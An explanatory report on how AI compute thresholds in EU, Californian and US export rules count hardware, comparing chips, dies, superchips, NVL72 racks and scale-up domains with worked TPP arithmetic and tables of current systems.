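# Counting AI chips for compute thresholds when fast interconnects span whole racks

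## What compute thresholds count, and how the rack replaced the server

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a law requires someone to act, such as by reporting to a government, assessing a model's risks or applying for an export licence. European and American rules on artificial intelligence now include such thresholds, and researchers have proposed stricter ones for international agreements. When applying these thresholds, there is more than one defensible way to count the computing power of the machines that now train and run large AI models.

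NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, builds the GB200 NVL72 into a single data-centre rack, and a buyer orders it as one system. The rack contains 18 computers, each with its own operating system; 36 modules that NVIDIA calls superchips; and 72 AI chips. Each chip package holds two pieces of processor silicon (dies), so the rack has 144 of these dies. If a rule began at 50 units, the owner of one rack would be below the threshold on a count of systems, computers or superchips, but above it on a count of chips or dies. The right count depends first on whether the threshold limits computing work or computing equipment, and then on what the threshold is for.

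### Work done and speed of work

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and the speed of equipment in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide power to halt large training runs, gives an example of each from the regulatory debate: 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, meaning a set of networked machines that a rule treats as one. A cluster that actually ran at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

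A training-compute threshold applies to the total computation used to train one model. The best known is in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which brings extra duties for its provider. The Commission says the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers there count both integer and floating-point operations, and they include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

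For thresholds like these, the boundary of the machine makes no difference. The total for a training run is a sum over the chips that took part:

total operations = (speed of chip 1 × seconds worked) + (speed of chip 2 × seconds worked) + …

where "speed" means the average rate the chip actually achieved. One can add the chips up host by host, or rack by rack, or all at once, and the sum stays the same. A numerical case shows it. For 16-bit arithmetic NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOPS for the whole GB200 NVL72, that is 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, or about half that without a shortcut that skips zeros, and real training runs slower than the peak. Take 10^17 as a round figure for what one rack sustains. It would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten racks would need about four months and a hundred racks under twelve days, if the speed grew in step with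 the number of racks. The developer's position under Article 51 is identical in all three cases, and it would be identical again if a lawyer persuaded everyone that a rack is really 18 machines.

The size of a machine isn't a problem for training-compute thresholds, but they have others. Someone must decide which computation counts as training, as California's legislators did for fine-tuning. Regulators also rely on developers' reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking a reported total.

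A hardware threshold limits the computing capacity that someone holds, connects or provides, so whether it applies can depend on what counts as one machine. For example, a duty might apply to every machine with more than ten AI chips. Nine servers with eight chips each have 72 chips in total, but none of them would fall under the duty. A GB200 NVL72 rack also has 72 chips, spread across 18 computers with four chips each. It would fall under the duty if the whole rack counts as one machine, but not if each computer is counted separately.

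### From eight chips in a server to 72 in a rack

A *chip* is one packaged AI processor as its maker sells it; NVIDIA's are called graphics processing units (GPUs). A *host* is one computer with its own central processor and operating system. A *scale-up domain* is the set of chips joined by the fastest links, which let them exchange data almost as parts of one machine. A *scale-out network* is the slower data-centre network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, that connects scale-up domains.

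Before rack-wide systems, the usual building block was an eight-GPU server, in which the host and the scale-up domain were the same box. The eight chips shared one operating system and communicated over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. Traffic to chips outside the server used the scale-out network. Someone drafting a rule could therefore use "server" to mean the computer, the product and the group of closely connected chips at once.

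With the GB200 NVL72, those meanings no longer refer to the same group of chips. Its NVLink connections extend beyond the individual computer to every chip in the rack, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip, so the scale-up domain grew from eight chips to 72, while the host shrank from eight chips to four. NVIDIA advertises the domain as one that "acts as a single, massive GPU". *NVL72*, a glossary entry by SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, similarly describes 72 accelerators on one high-speed fabric that behave more like one large machine than a cluster. SemiAnalysis adds that the name refers to the size of the domain, not to a particular generation of chip. The later GB300 and Vera Rubin systems are also NVL72 racks.

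How far the rack works as one machine depends on the job. Some large models consist of many sub-networks, called experts. Operators can spread these over several chips, but the chips must then exchange a lot of data for every word or word-fragment the model produces. In one SemiAnalysis comparison using the model DeepSeek R1, the operator of a GB200 rack could spread the experts over as many as 32 chips, against eight on servers with the B200, a chip of the same generation. The rack's output per chip was up to 4.4 times higher at one particular response speed. SemiAnalysis also warns that, for models that make little use of such spreading, NVL72 systems sometimes deliver less for their cost than eight-chip servers. The engineering therefore gives a regulator a reason to treat the rack as one machine, but that reason is weaker for some workloads.

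The effect on counting is easier to pin down. In the small print to its claims about training speed, NVIDIA compares 4,096 eight-GPU servers of the older H100 generation with 456 GB200 NVL72 racks. The two installations have practically the same number of chips. Multiplying out the other units gives this:

| Unit | One H100 server | One GB200 NVL72 rack | 4,096 servers | 456 racks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
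| System, or scale-up domain | 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 456 |
| Host | 1 | 18 | 4,096 | 8,208 |
| Superchip | none | 36 | none | 16,416 |
| Chip | 8 | 72 | 32,768 | 32,832 |
| Processor die | 8 | 144 | 32,768 | 65,664 |

The newer installation has one-ninth as many systems as the older one but twice as many hosts. Without any amendment, a limit of 1,000 systems, written with eight-GPU servers in mind, would have risen from 8,000 chips to 72,000, and a limit of 1,000 hosts would have fallen from 8,000 chips to 4,000. The number of chips barely changes, but a chip count doesn't reflect speed, and a GB200 chip is considerably faster than an H100. This is one reason US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed and number format.

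### Why regulators count hardware at all

Training-compute thresholds avoid this difficulty. The main reason to regulate hardware anyway is that chips, buildings and power connections exist before training starts. A training run's compute total does not exist until the run is over, and then the developer is the one who knows it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose controls that take effect before a dangerous model exists, at the points where companies make chips, ship them and give customers access to them.

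Ansari gives three properties that distinguish computing power from data and algorithms as a target for regulation. It is detectable, because large training runs need facilities that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone the chips. It is also quantifiable, and cloud companies already have much of the information because they record which chips a customer used, for how many hours and in what network arrangement, for billing.

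Hardware is still only a stand-in for what regulators care about. A large cluster may be used for forecasting the weather or running a model that someone else trained, and a power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use raises a false alarm. A customer whom one provider turns away can also divide the work among several. A hardware threshold does capture how quickly the hardware's holder *could* cross a training threshold. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, or in about five weeks if it achieves a third of its rated speed. A single rack at the 10^17 assumed above would take more than thirty years.

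That fraction of rated speed depends partly on the links between the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that interconnect bandwidth is crucial for large training clusters, but they would use it only for secondary checks because they think it is too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. US Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, did include bandwidth in its test for large clusters, which combined 10^20 operations per second with networking of 100 gigabits per second. Including the links brings a rule closer to what a cluster can do, but the people applying it have to decide which connections count.

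### Unit, grouping and total

Anyone who writes a hardware threshold has to settle three questions:

- What is one unit?
- Which units are added together?
- At what total does the duty begin?

Public attention goes mostly to the total, but the other two can matter as much, as a pair of US export rules shows. Both came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, and use TPP as the unit. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had an exception for small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year for any one recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate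 parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the newer threshold "notably low" because the older rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The arithmetic is right, but the two rules count different things. The older exception counted a year's shipments to one recipient, while the newer rule counts the capacity that the restricted companies can use at one site or across "linked data centers", separate facilities networked to work as a whole. An operator could own far more than 12,000,000 TPP and stay under the newer threshold by renting almost none of it to such companies.

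Using a performance unit like TPP also solves part of the problem of how to count a rack. If a rule adds up the ratings of all the chips in a building, the total is the same whether they sit in nine servers or one rack. The problem remains when a rule groups chips by how they are connected, as in Executive Order 14110, because which chips go into the sum then depends on the wiring.

### What is in force in December 2026

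Two sets of hardware thresholds apply in the United States. The older set applies to individual chips. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences to export chips above certain performance levels to China, and it revised those controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The other set is in the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations, and that Congress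 has not passed the bill that would have widened the agency's powers.

Two other American thresholds no longer apply. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its cluster test, in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the small-order exception among the provisions removed.

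International thresholds exist only as proposals, which Ansari described in April 2026 as being at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Al Ramiah and colleagues made one of these proposals. Others would set the threshold so low that the owner of a single rack would exceed it.

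## What counts as one chip

A duty that starts at 1,000 chips needs a definition of "chip". An AI processor goes through several stages of assembly before it reaches a data center, and manufacturers, resellers and journalists use "GPU" for the product at more than one of those stages.

The smallest unit that could count as one chip is the die. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, called the reticle, which limits the size of a die. NVIDIA gets around this limit by placing two reticle-sized dies side by side in one *package*, which also holds fast memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists two such dies for both the B200 and its successor, the B300.

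Packages then go onto boards. A *module* carries one package and plugs into a server, so there is one chip per module. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server holds eight modules. A *superchip* is NVIDIA's term for a board that combines several processors. The GB200 superchip has one central processor (CPU) and two GPUs, so a rack of 72 chips has 36 superchips. Glenn K. Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on supercomputing hardware, describes the GB300 as a single board with two CPUs and four GPUs, replacing two boards with half as many of each. A reseller's product page, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, lists 18 superchips per rack, which fits that design. A limit of 1,000 superchips would therefore allow 2,000 chips of the GB200 generation and 4,000 of the GB300 generation.

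### From packages to dies and back

The "72" in NVL72 counts packages. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced its next generation of rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* explained that the new number did not mean twice as many GPUs. Glenn K. Lockwood notes that the planned rack still had 72 packages with two dies each, like the GB200 rack. The number doubled because NVIDIA had started to call each die a GPU.

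The new convention of counting dies lasted less than a year. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA presented the system as the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company had decided to keep counting packages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) gives the apparent reason, which is that a name based on dies would have differed too much from the earlier names. The advertised count had doubled and then halved, while the rack had 72 packages throughout. If a law had set a threshold of 100 GPUs and let the manufacturer define "GPU", one Vera Rubin rack would have been above the threshold by the count announced in 2025 and below it by the count announced in 2026.

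Counting dies in one system and packages in another can also give two different systems the same label. NVIDIA has planned Rubin Ultra, with four dies in each package, for the second half of 2027, and has announced a system called the NVL576. Glenn K. Lockwood lists that system with 576 GPUs, counting each die as a GPU, which works out to 144 packages. Counted by package, it would be an NVL144, the name NVIDIA had given to a rack with half as many packages.

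### How US export rules rate a chip

American export controls do not depend on what a manufacturer calls a GPU. The control list has an entry, numbered 3A090, for advanced "integrated circuits", and its main measure is total processing performance. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

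TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these steps make up most of the computation in a neural network. The multiplication and the addition count as two operations on datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore usually the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of A or B, whichever is longer. Many chips add up their results in a longer format, but this does not affect TPP.

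If a chip can work with several bit lengths, BIS counts the highest TPP. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds their TPPs together. The speed is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the agency's control levels, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

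The formula refers to an "integrated circuit" and does not mention packages, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) treats a package of several small dies, or chiplets, as one item when explaining how to measure its silicon. On that reading, the two dies in a Blackwell package are processing units of one integrated circuit, so the exporter adds their ratings whether or not NVIDIA calls each die a GPU.

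The package boundary still matters for controls on individual chips. A die with a TPP of 3,000 is below the 4,800 threshold, but a package with two of them has a TPP of 6,000. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a similar way to get around its rules. A customer orders dies that each fall just below 50 billion transistors, the level at which a factory was supposed to become suspicious, and then hires a different company to combine them into a package that exceeds the export limit.

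A buyer can also use a larger number of weaker chips. The *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that officials were worried about Chinese companies training large models on chips that each had a TPP below 4,800. In 2023, BIS responded by adding a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies. Data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can now fall under the controls if their density is high enough. Splitting a package into two equal halves doesn't change the density, because each half has half the TPP and half the die area.

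For boards and complete computers, BIS checks whether any chip inside meets the limit for the upper category of 3A090. One GB200 chip therefore makes its superchip and the whole rack subject to export controls. The licence application accounts for the size of the shipment by having the exporter add up the TPP of every integrated circuit, according to the copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether a superchip is one unit or several.

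### Sparse speeds, dense speeds and H100-equivalents

The 3A090 formula uses a chip's *dense* speed, which assumes that the chip skips no arithmetic. The most prominent speed on a datasheet is often the *sparse* speed, which is normally twice as high. NVIDIA's chips can skip part of the arithmetic when a model's parameters contain a regular pattern of zeros, two in every group of four, and the company calculates the sparse speed as if the chip had performed the skipped operations. A model without this pattern gets only the dense speed.

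For the GB200 superchip, NVIDIA lists 10 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, or 10,000 trillion operations per second. That is the sparse speed of two chips. One chip therefore has a sparse speed of 5,000 trillion and a dense speed of 2,500 trillion. The dense speeds at the three bit lengths that matter most for AI all lead to the same TPP:

- 16 bits: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000
- 8 bits: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- 4 bits: 10,000 × 4 = 40,000

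Someone who used the superchip's listed 16-bit speed without either correction would get 160,000.

The three results agree because the chip's speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. As long as this holds, a manufacturer cannot raise a chip's rating by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. The rule that the highest TPP counts also matters, because at 64 bits, the format for many scientific simulations, the GB200 chip performs only 40 trillion operations per second, and its TPP would be 2,560.

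The H100 version for eight-GPU servers has a dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the same calculation gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. An *H100-equivalent* is the performance of one H100, used as a unit for measuring other hardware. A GB200 chip is 40,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 2.53 H100-equivalents. The rack has a TPP of 72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000, which is 182 H100-equivalents. Counting dies instead of chips gives the same total, because the rack has 144 dies at 20,000 each.

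TPP also distinguishes the two installations in NVIDIA's training comparison, which a chip count could not do. The 4,096 older servers total about 519 million TPP, and the 456 racks total about 1.31 billion.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents requires speeds measured at the same precision, either all dense or all sparse. Dividing the GB200 chip's sparse 4-bit speed (20,000 trillion operations per second) by the H100's dense 16-bit speed (989 trillion) makes the chip appear to be worth 20 H100s, eight times too many. Tom's Hardware's table of the two Blackwell generations probably mixes dense and sparse speeds. It lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaFLOPS for the B200 and 10 for the B300, but NVIDIA lists identical 8-bit speeds for the GB200 and GB300 racks, and 10 petaFLOPS per chip is exactly the sparse figure. Using that figure in the TPP formula would give the B300 a rating of 80,000.

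The TPP formula omits several things that affect a machine's usefulness, including memory, which determines how large a model the chips can hold, and the connections between chips. A group of 182 H100s would fill 23 eight-GPU servers and exchange data between servers over the slower network, yet it has the same TPP as one GB200 rack. BIS's original 2022 test for chips included a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for their links, but the agency dropped that part in 2023. TPP is also a theoretical maximum, so a chip has the same TPP whether it is always busy or spends half its time waiting for data.

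### The GB300 and the limits of one number

The GB300 rack has the same number of chips as the GB200 rack and mostly the same speeds. For both racks, NVIDIA lists sparse speeds of 360 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, 720 at 8 bits and 1,440 at 4 bits. The dense 4-bit speed rose from 720 petaFLOPS to 1,080, which is 15,000 trillion operations per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the same per-chip figure and confirms that the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged from the GB200.

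With the GB300, then, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and the three TPP calculations no longer agree:

- 16 bits: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000
- 8 bits: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- 4 bits: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The highest value counts, so the chip's TPP is 60,000. Its 16-bit performance is still that of a GB200 chip. The number of H100-equivalents now depends on which comparison one makes:

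| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPP per chip | 15,824 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip, by TPP | 1 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| H100-equivalents per chip, by 16-bit speed | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| TPP per 72-chip rack | – | 2,880,000 | 4,320,000 |
| H100-equivalents per rack, by TPP | – | 182 | 273 |
| H100-equivalents per rack, by 16-bit speed | – | 182 | 182 |

Halving the headline figure, the usual shortcut for removing sparsity, also fails here. Half of 1,440 is 720, which was the correct dense speed for the GB200 but is a third too low for the GB300. An exporter who used 720 would calculate a TPP of 40,000 and miss the increase.

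The increase helps only work done with 4-bit numbers. Operators can often run a finished model at 4 bits, and the GB300 is then up to 50 percent faster at arithmetic than the GB200. Developers who train at 8 or 16 bits get no extra arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's marketing makes the same distinction: the specifications that Glenn K. Lockwood reproduces list the rack's dense 4-bit speed "for inference" (running a model) and its 8-bit speed "for training". For a threshold meant to catch large training runs, TPP therefore overrates the GB300 by half relative to the GB200, unless developers begin to train mainly at 4 bits. The higher rating is easier to defend if the threshold is meant to limit the capacity to run models.

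Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA increased the chip's 4-bit speed by reducing its 8-bit integer and 64-bit performance. From the GB200 rack to the GB300 rack, the listed 8-bit integer speed fell 97 percent, from 720 to 24 quadrillion operations per second, and the 64-bit speed fell from 2,880 to 100 teraFLOPS. GPU memory rose from 13.4 to 20 terabytes, which SemiAnalysis says lets the GB300 rack hold larger models and longer contexts. None of these changes affects the rating, because it counts only the highest TPP.

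The gap between formats may persist with Rubin Ultra, for which NVIDIA has announced 15 exaFLOPS at 4 bits and 5 at 8 bits, again a ratio of three to one. If both are dense speeds, a rating based on the 4-bit figure will again be 50 percent higher than one based on the 8-bit figure.

A rule that counted "Blackwell chips" would treat four chips with different ratings as equal. Lockwood gives dense 4-bit speeds of 9 petaFLOPS for the stand-alone B200 and 14 for the stand-alone B300, which correspond to TPPs of 36,000 and 56,000. The versions in the racks are slightly faster, with TPPs of 40,000 and 60,000.

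### What "1,000 GB300s" could have meant

In early 2026 the US government considered a rule that, according to press accounts, measured its lowest tier in units of a named product. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that the Commerce Department had drafted regulations requiring companies to get permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving details, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the draft as preliminary, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

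Accounts of the draft use different units. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* puts the lowest tier at up to 1,000 "Nvidia GB300 GPUs", while an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai puts it at fewer than 1,000 GB300 GPUs "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". For larger orders, the Reuters reports refer only to "chips". Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 would have needed assurances between governments, according to the version in Republic World (2026). For 200,000 or more, the possible requirements were security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centers, Freifeld (2026) reported.

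"GB300 GPU" most naturally means one package, and that is probably what the drafters intended. But NVIDIA's specifications call the processor a Blackwell Ultra GPU and use "GB300" for the rack and for a desktop superchip. A company with an order near the limit would have had reason to argue for a larger unit. The possible readings of the first tier are far apart:

| Meaning of one "GB300" | Chips in 1,000 units | Total TPP |
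|---|---:|---:|
| Die, as in NVIDIA's 2025 usage | 500 | 30 million |
| Package | 1,000 | 60 million |
| Superchip with two GPUs, as in the GB200 | 2,000 | 120 million |
| Superchip with four GPUs | 4,000 | 240 million |
| NVL72 rack | 72,000 | 4.32 billion |

The first and last rows are far-fetched, but the two superchip readings are plausible. If "GB300" meant a superchip with two GPUs, the tier would be twice as large as on the package reading, and if it meant the four-GPU board, the tier would be four times as large. The same factors would apply to the tier at 200,000 if its unit was also the GB300. If its unit was any advanced chip, an order of 200,000 GB300 packages, with a total TPP of 12 billion, would face the same conditions as an order of 200,000 H100s, with a total of about 3.2 billion.

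A phrase like "equivalent computing capacity" would help with other products only if the rule also included a way to measure equivalence. For example, 1,000 GB300 chips are equivalent to about 3,790 H100s by TPP but only about 2,530 by 16-bit speed.

The drafters could have avoided the product name by setting the tier at 60 million TPP. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule took this approach. Its limit of 26,900,000 TPP equals almost exactly 1,700 H100s, and it converts to 672 GB200 chips or 448 GB300 chips with no dispute over what the names mean. A TPP limit still has the 4-bit problem. At 60 million TPP, a buyer could order 1,500 GB200 chips but only 1,000 GB300s, although the two chips are equally fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

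## What counts as one machine: server, tray, rack or larger domain

A rule has to define what counts as one machine if it applies to each machine above a certain size, or if it adds chips together only when fast links join them.

### How an NVL72 rack is built

The 18 computers in a GB200 NVL72 are flat metal boxes, called compute trays, that slide into the rack. Each has two CPUs and four GPUs. According to the GB300 parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a tray also has its own main memory, boot drive, network adapters and management controller. A tray therefore has most of the parts of a stand-alone server, but it draws its power from shelves that supply the whole rack.

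Nine more trays sit in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above them and eight below. They contain NVLink switches and no GPUs. NVIDIA gives the details of the wiring:

- Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, and copper cables lead from these ports to the switch trays.
- Each switch tray has 144 ports, enough for two from each of the 72 GPUs.
- The nine switch trays have 1,296 ports in total, exactly as many as the 72 GPUs.

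Data can therefore travel between any two GPUs through the switches without passing through a third GPU, whether or not the two are in the same tray. Each port carries 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and 18 ports give each GPU the advertised 1.8 terabytes per second.

Comparing this with the network between racks requires converting the figures, because manufacturers usually quote NVLink speeds in bytes and for both directions together, but network speeds in bits and for one direction. Half of 1.8 terabytes per second is 900 gigabytes per second, and multiplying by eight gives 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a network port of 400 Gbit/s per chip for the GB200, so NVLink is 18 times as fast. Dividing 1,800 by 400 without converting would give 4.5.

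For the GB300 the ratio is only 9, because NVIDIA doubled the network speed to 800 Gbit/s per chip. (*Appendix B* prints "800 GB/s", but this must be an error, because the cable parts in the same list have two 400-gigabit ports.) The ratio varies even more between manufacturers. AMD advertises 260 terabytes per second inside its Helios rack and 43 to the outside. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the seventh generation of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have fast links to one another and a comparatively slow connection to the data-center network.

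| One-way speed per chip, Gbit/s | Scale-up links | Network | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, eight-GPU server | 3,600 | 400 | 9 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 7,200 | 400 | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 7,200 | 800 | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 7.5 |
| AMD Helios | about 14,400 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,800 | 100 | 48 |

The Helios row assumes that AMD's 260 terabytes per second counts both directions, as AMD's network total does. The Vera Rubin row uses NVIDIA's current figure of 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per chip. NVIDIA originally listed 14.4 terabytes per second for each four-GPU tray, or 3.6 per chip, which would make the ratio 9.

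A rule that defined a machine as a group of chips whose links are at least ten times as fast as the network would cover the GB200 and Ironwood but miss the other four. A fixed speed threshold is a better test, but the rule has to specify whether the threshold applies per chip or per link. One NVLink port on a GB200 carries 400 Gbit/s in each direction, the same as the chip's network port. NVLink is faster only because each chip has 18 of these ports, so a per-link test could not distinguish the connections inside the rack from the network outside it.

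### Six tests of "one machine"

Suppose again that a duty applies to every machine with more than ten AI chips. There are at least six ways to decide whether an NVL72 rack is one machine.

The one-chassis test counts each box as one machine. The rack has 18 boxes with four GPUs each, or 27 boxes if the switch trays are included, and no box has more than ten chips. An inspector can apply the test by looking, but the boxes depend on the rack for power and for the links that customers pay for.

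**One operating system.** NVIDIA's documentation uses this test when it defines a node as "an OS instance with at least one GPU". The count is again 18, because the GPU requirement excludes the switch trays, on which NVIDIA also installs an operating system. The test is easy to manipulate, since an operator can divide one host into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, without changing the hardware.

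**Directly addressable shared memory.** Under this test, chips belong to one machine if one chip can read and write another's memory by its address. On an NVL72, this takes some preparation:

1. A program on one tray reserves a block of GPU memory and obtains a handle, which is an identifier for that block.
2. The program sends the handle to the programs that are working on the same job on other trays.
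3. A service called IMEX, which runs on every tray, passes on the information about where the block is. These messages go over ordinary Ethernet.
4. The GPU driver on the receiving tray assigns the block an address of its own. When a program there uses that address, its GPU fetches the data over NVLink.

After that, the rack is one machine with 72 chips and 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory. It also remains 18 separate computers, since IMEX checks permissions each time they share memory, as NVIDIA explains. If an operator hasn't started the service, jobs that span several trays fail. CoreWeave, a company that rents out such racks, tells customers that they can ignore IMEX if their work doesn't use memory across trays. A legal test would therefore have to depend on whether the chips *can* share memory. If it depended on whether they do, the number of machines could change with every job.

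One definition counts chips as a single machine if all-to-all links connect them at or above a set speed. Under this definition, a GB200 rack is one machine if the required speed is more than 400 and at most 7,200 Gbit/s per chip. At 400 or below, the network between racks also qualifies, and the machine may grow to include the whole data center. For GB300 racks, this happens at 800 or below.

If a machine is one product as sold, the rack counts as one machine because NVIDIA sells it as one system. But the count depends on how the seller packages the hardware. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out the same hardware as "instances", its term for rented virtual computers, so a customer may rent several products in a rack that its owner bought as one. AWS's *Configure UltraServer instances* explains how to connect GPUs across several instances over NVLink.

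There is a case for counting a group of parts as one machine if the failure of one stops the rest, or if software schedules them as a unit. An example readout in NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* covers seven racks, which would have 126 compute trays if they were full. Three trays are missing, one is unhealthy and one GPU has no working NVLink connection, yet the software rates all seven NVLink domains as healthy. So trays can fail separately, although a fault in the shared power supply could affect many at once. Scheduling software assigns jobs to nodes, but it needs data on which nodes share a rack. On CoreWeave, the parts of a job that share memory must run on nodes in the same NVLink domain.

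| Test | Eight-GPU H100 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | 1 | 18, or 27 with switch trays |
| Operating system | 1 | 18, or 27 with switch trays |
| Shared memory | 1 | 1, once the operator has set it up |
| All-to-all links | 1 | 1, if the required speed is above 400 and up to 7,200 Gbit/s per chip |
| Product | 1 | 1 when bought, possibly several when rented |
| Failure or scheduling | 1 | 18, with jobs that can span several |

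The tests all give the same result for an older server but different results for a rack, and the best test depends on why the rule exists. The chassis and operating-system tests reflect how technicians install and manage the equipment, which has little to do with the models it can train. The memory and link tests are more relevant to training, but inspectors have to check software settings and datasheets to apply them.

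### Scale-up domains at the end of 2026

The links test is also the easiest to extend to other manufacturers, because each now sells or plans a scale-up domain much larger than eight chips. The table below uses the manufacturers' own figures where possible. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* provide the Amazon figures. The Helios figures are from AMD (2026), and the Huawei figures are from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote by a company executive (Xu, 2025). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) provides the figures for Google's newest chips. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis, and those for NVIDIA's future systems come from press reports.

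| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, both directions (TB/s) | Peak 8-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.9 | 16 | Shipping since before 2025 |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | 360 | Shipping |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.0 | 1,260 | Shipping, 2026 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 3.6 | 1,400 | Launched July 2026 |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | – | 83 | Introduced December 2024 |
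| Trainium3 UltraServer, Gen1 | 64 | 2.2 | 161 | Shipping |
| Trainium3 UltraServer, Gen2 | 144 | 2.2 | 362 | Shipping since December 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix384) | 384 | 0.8 | 300, probably at 16 bits | Shipping since March 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 2.0 | 8,000 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 2.2 | 30,000 | Planned for late 2027 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1.2 | 42,500 | Shipping (as a cloud service) |
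| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,024 active | – | 10,300 at 4 bits | Announced April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2.4 | 121,000 at 4 bits | Announced April 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | – | about 5,000 | Planned for late 2027 |
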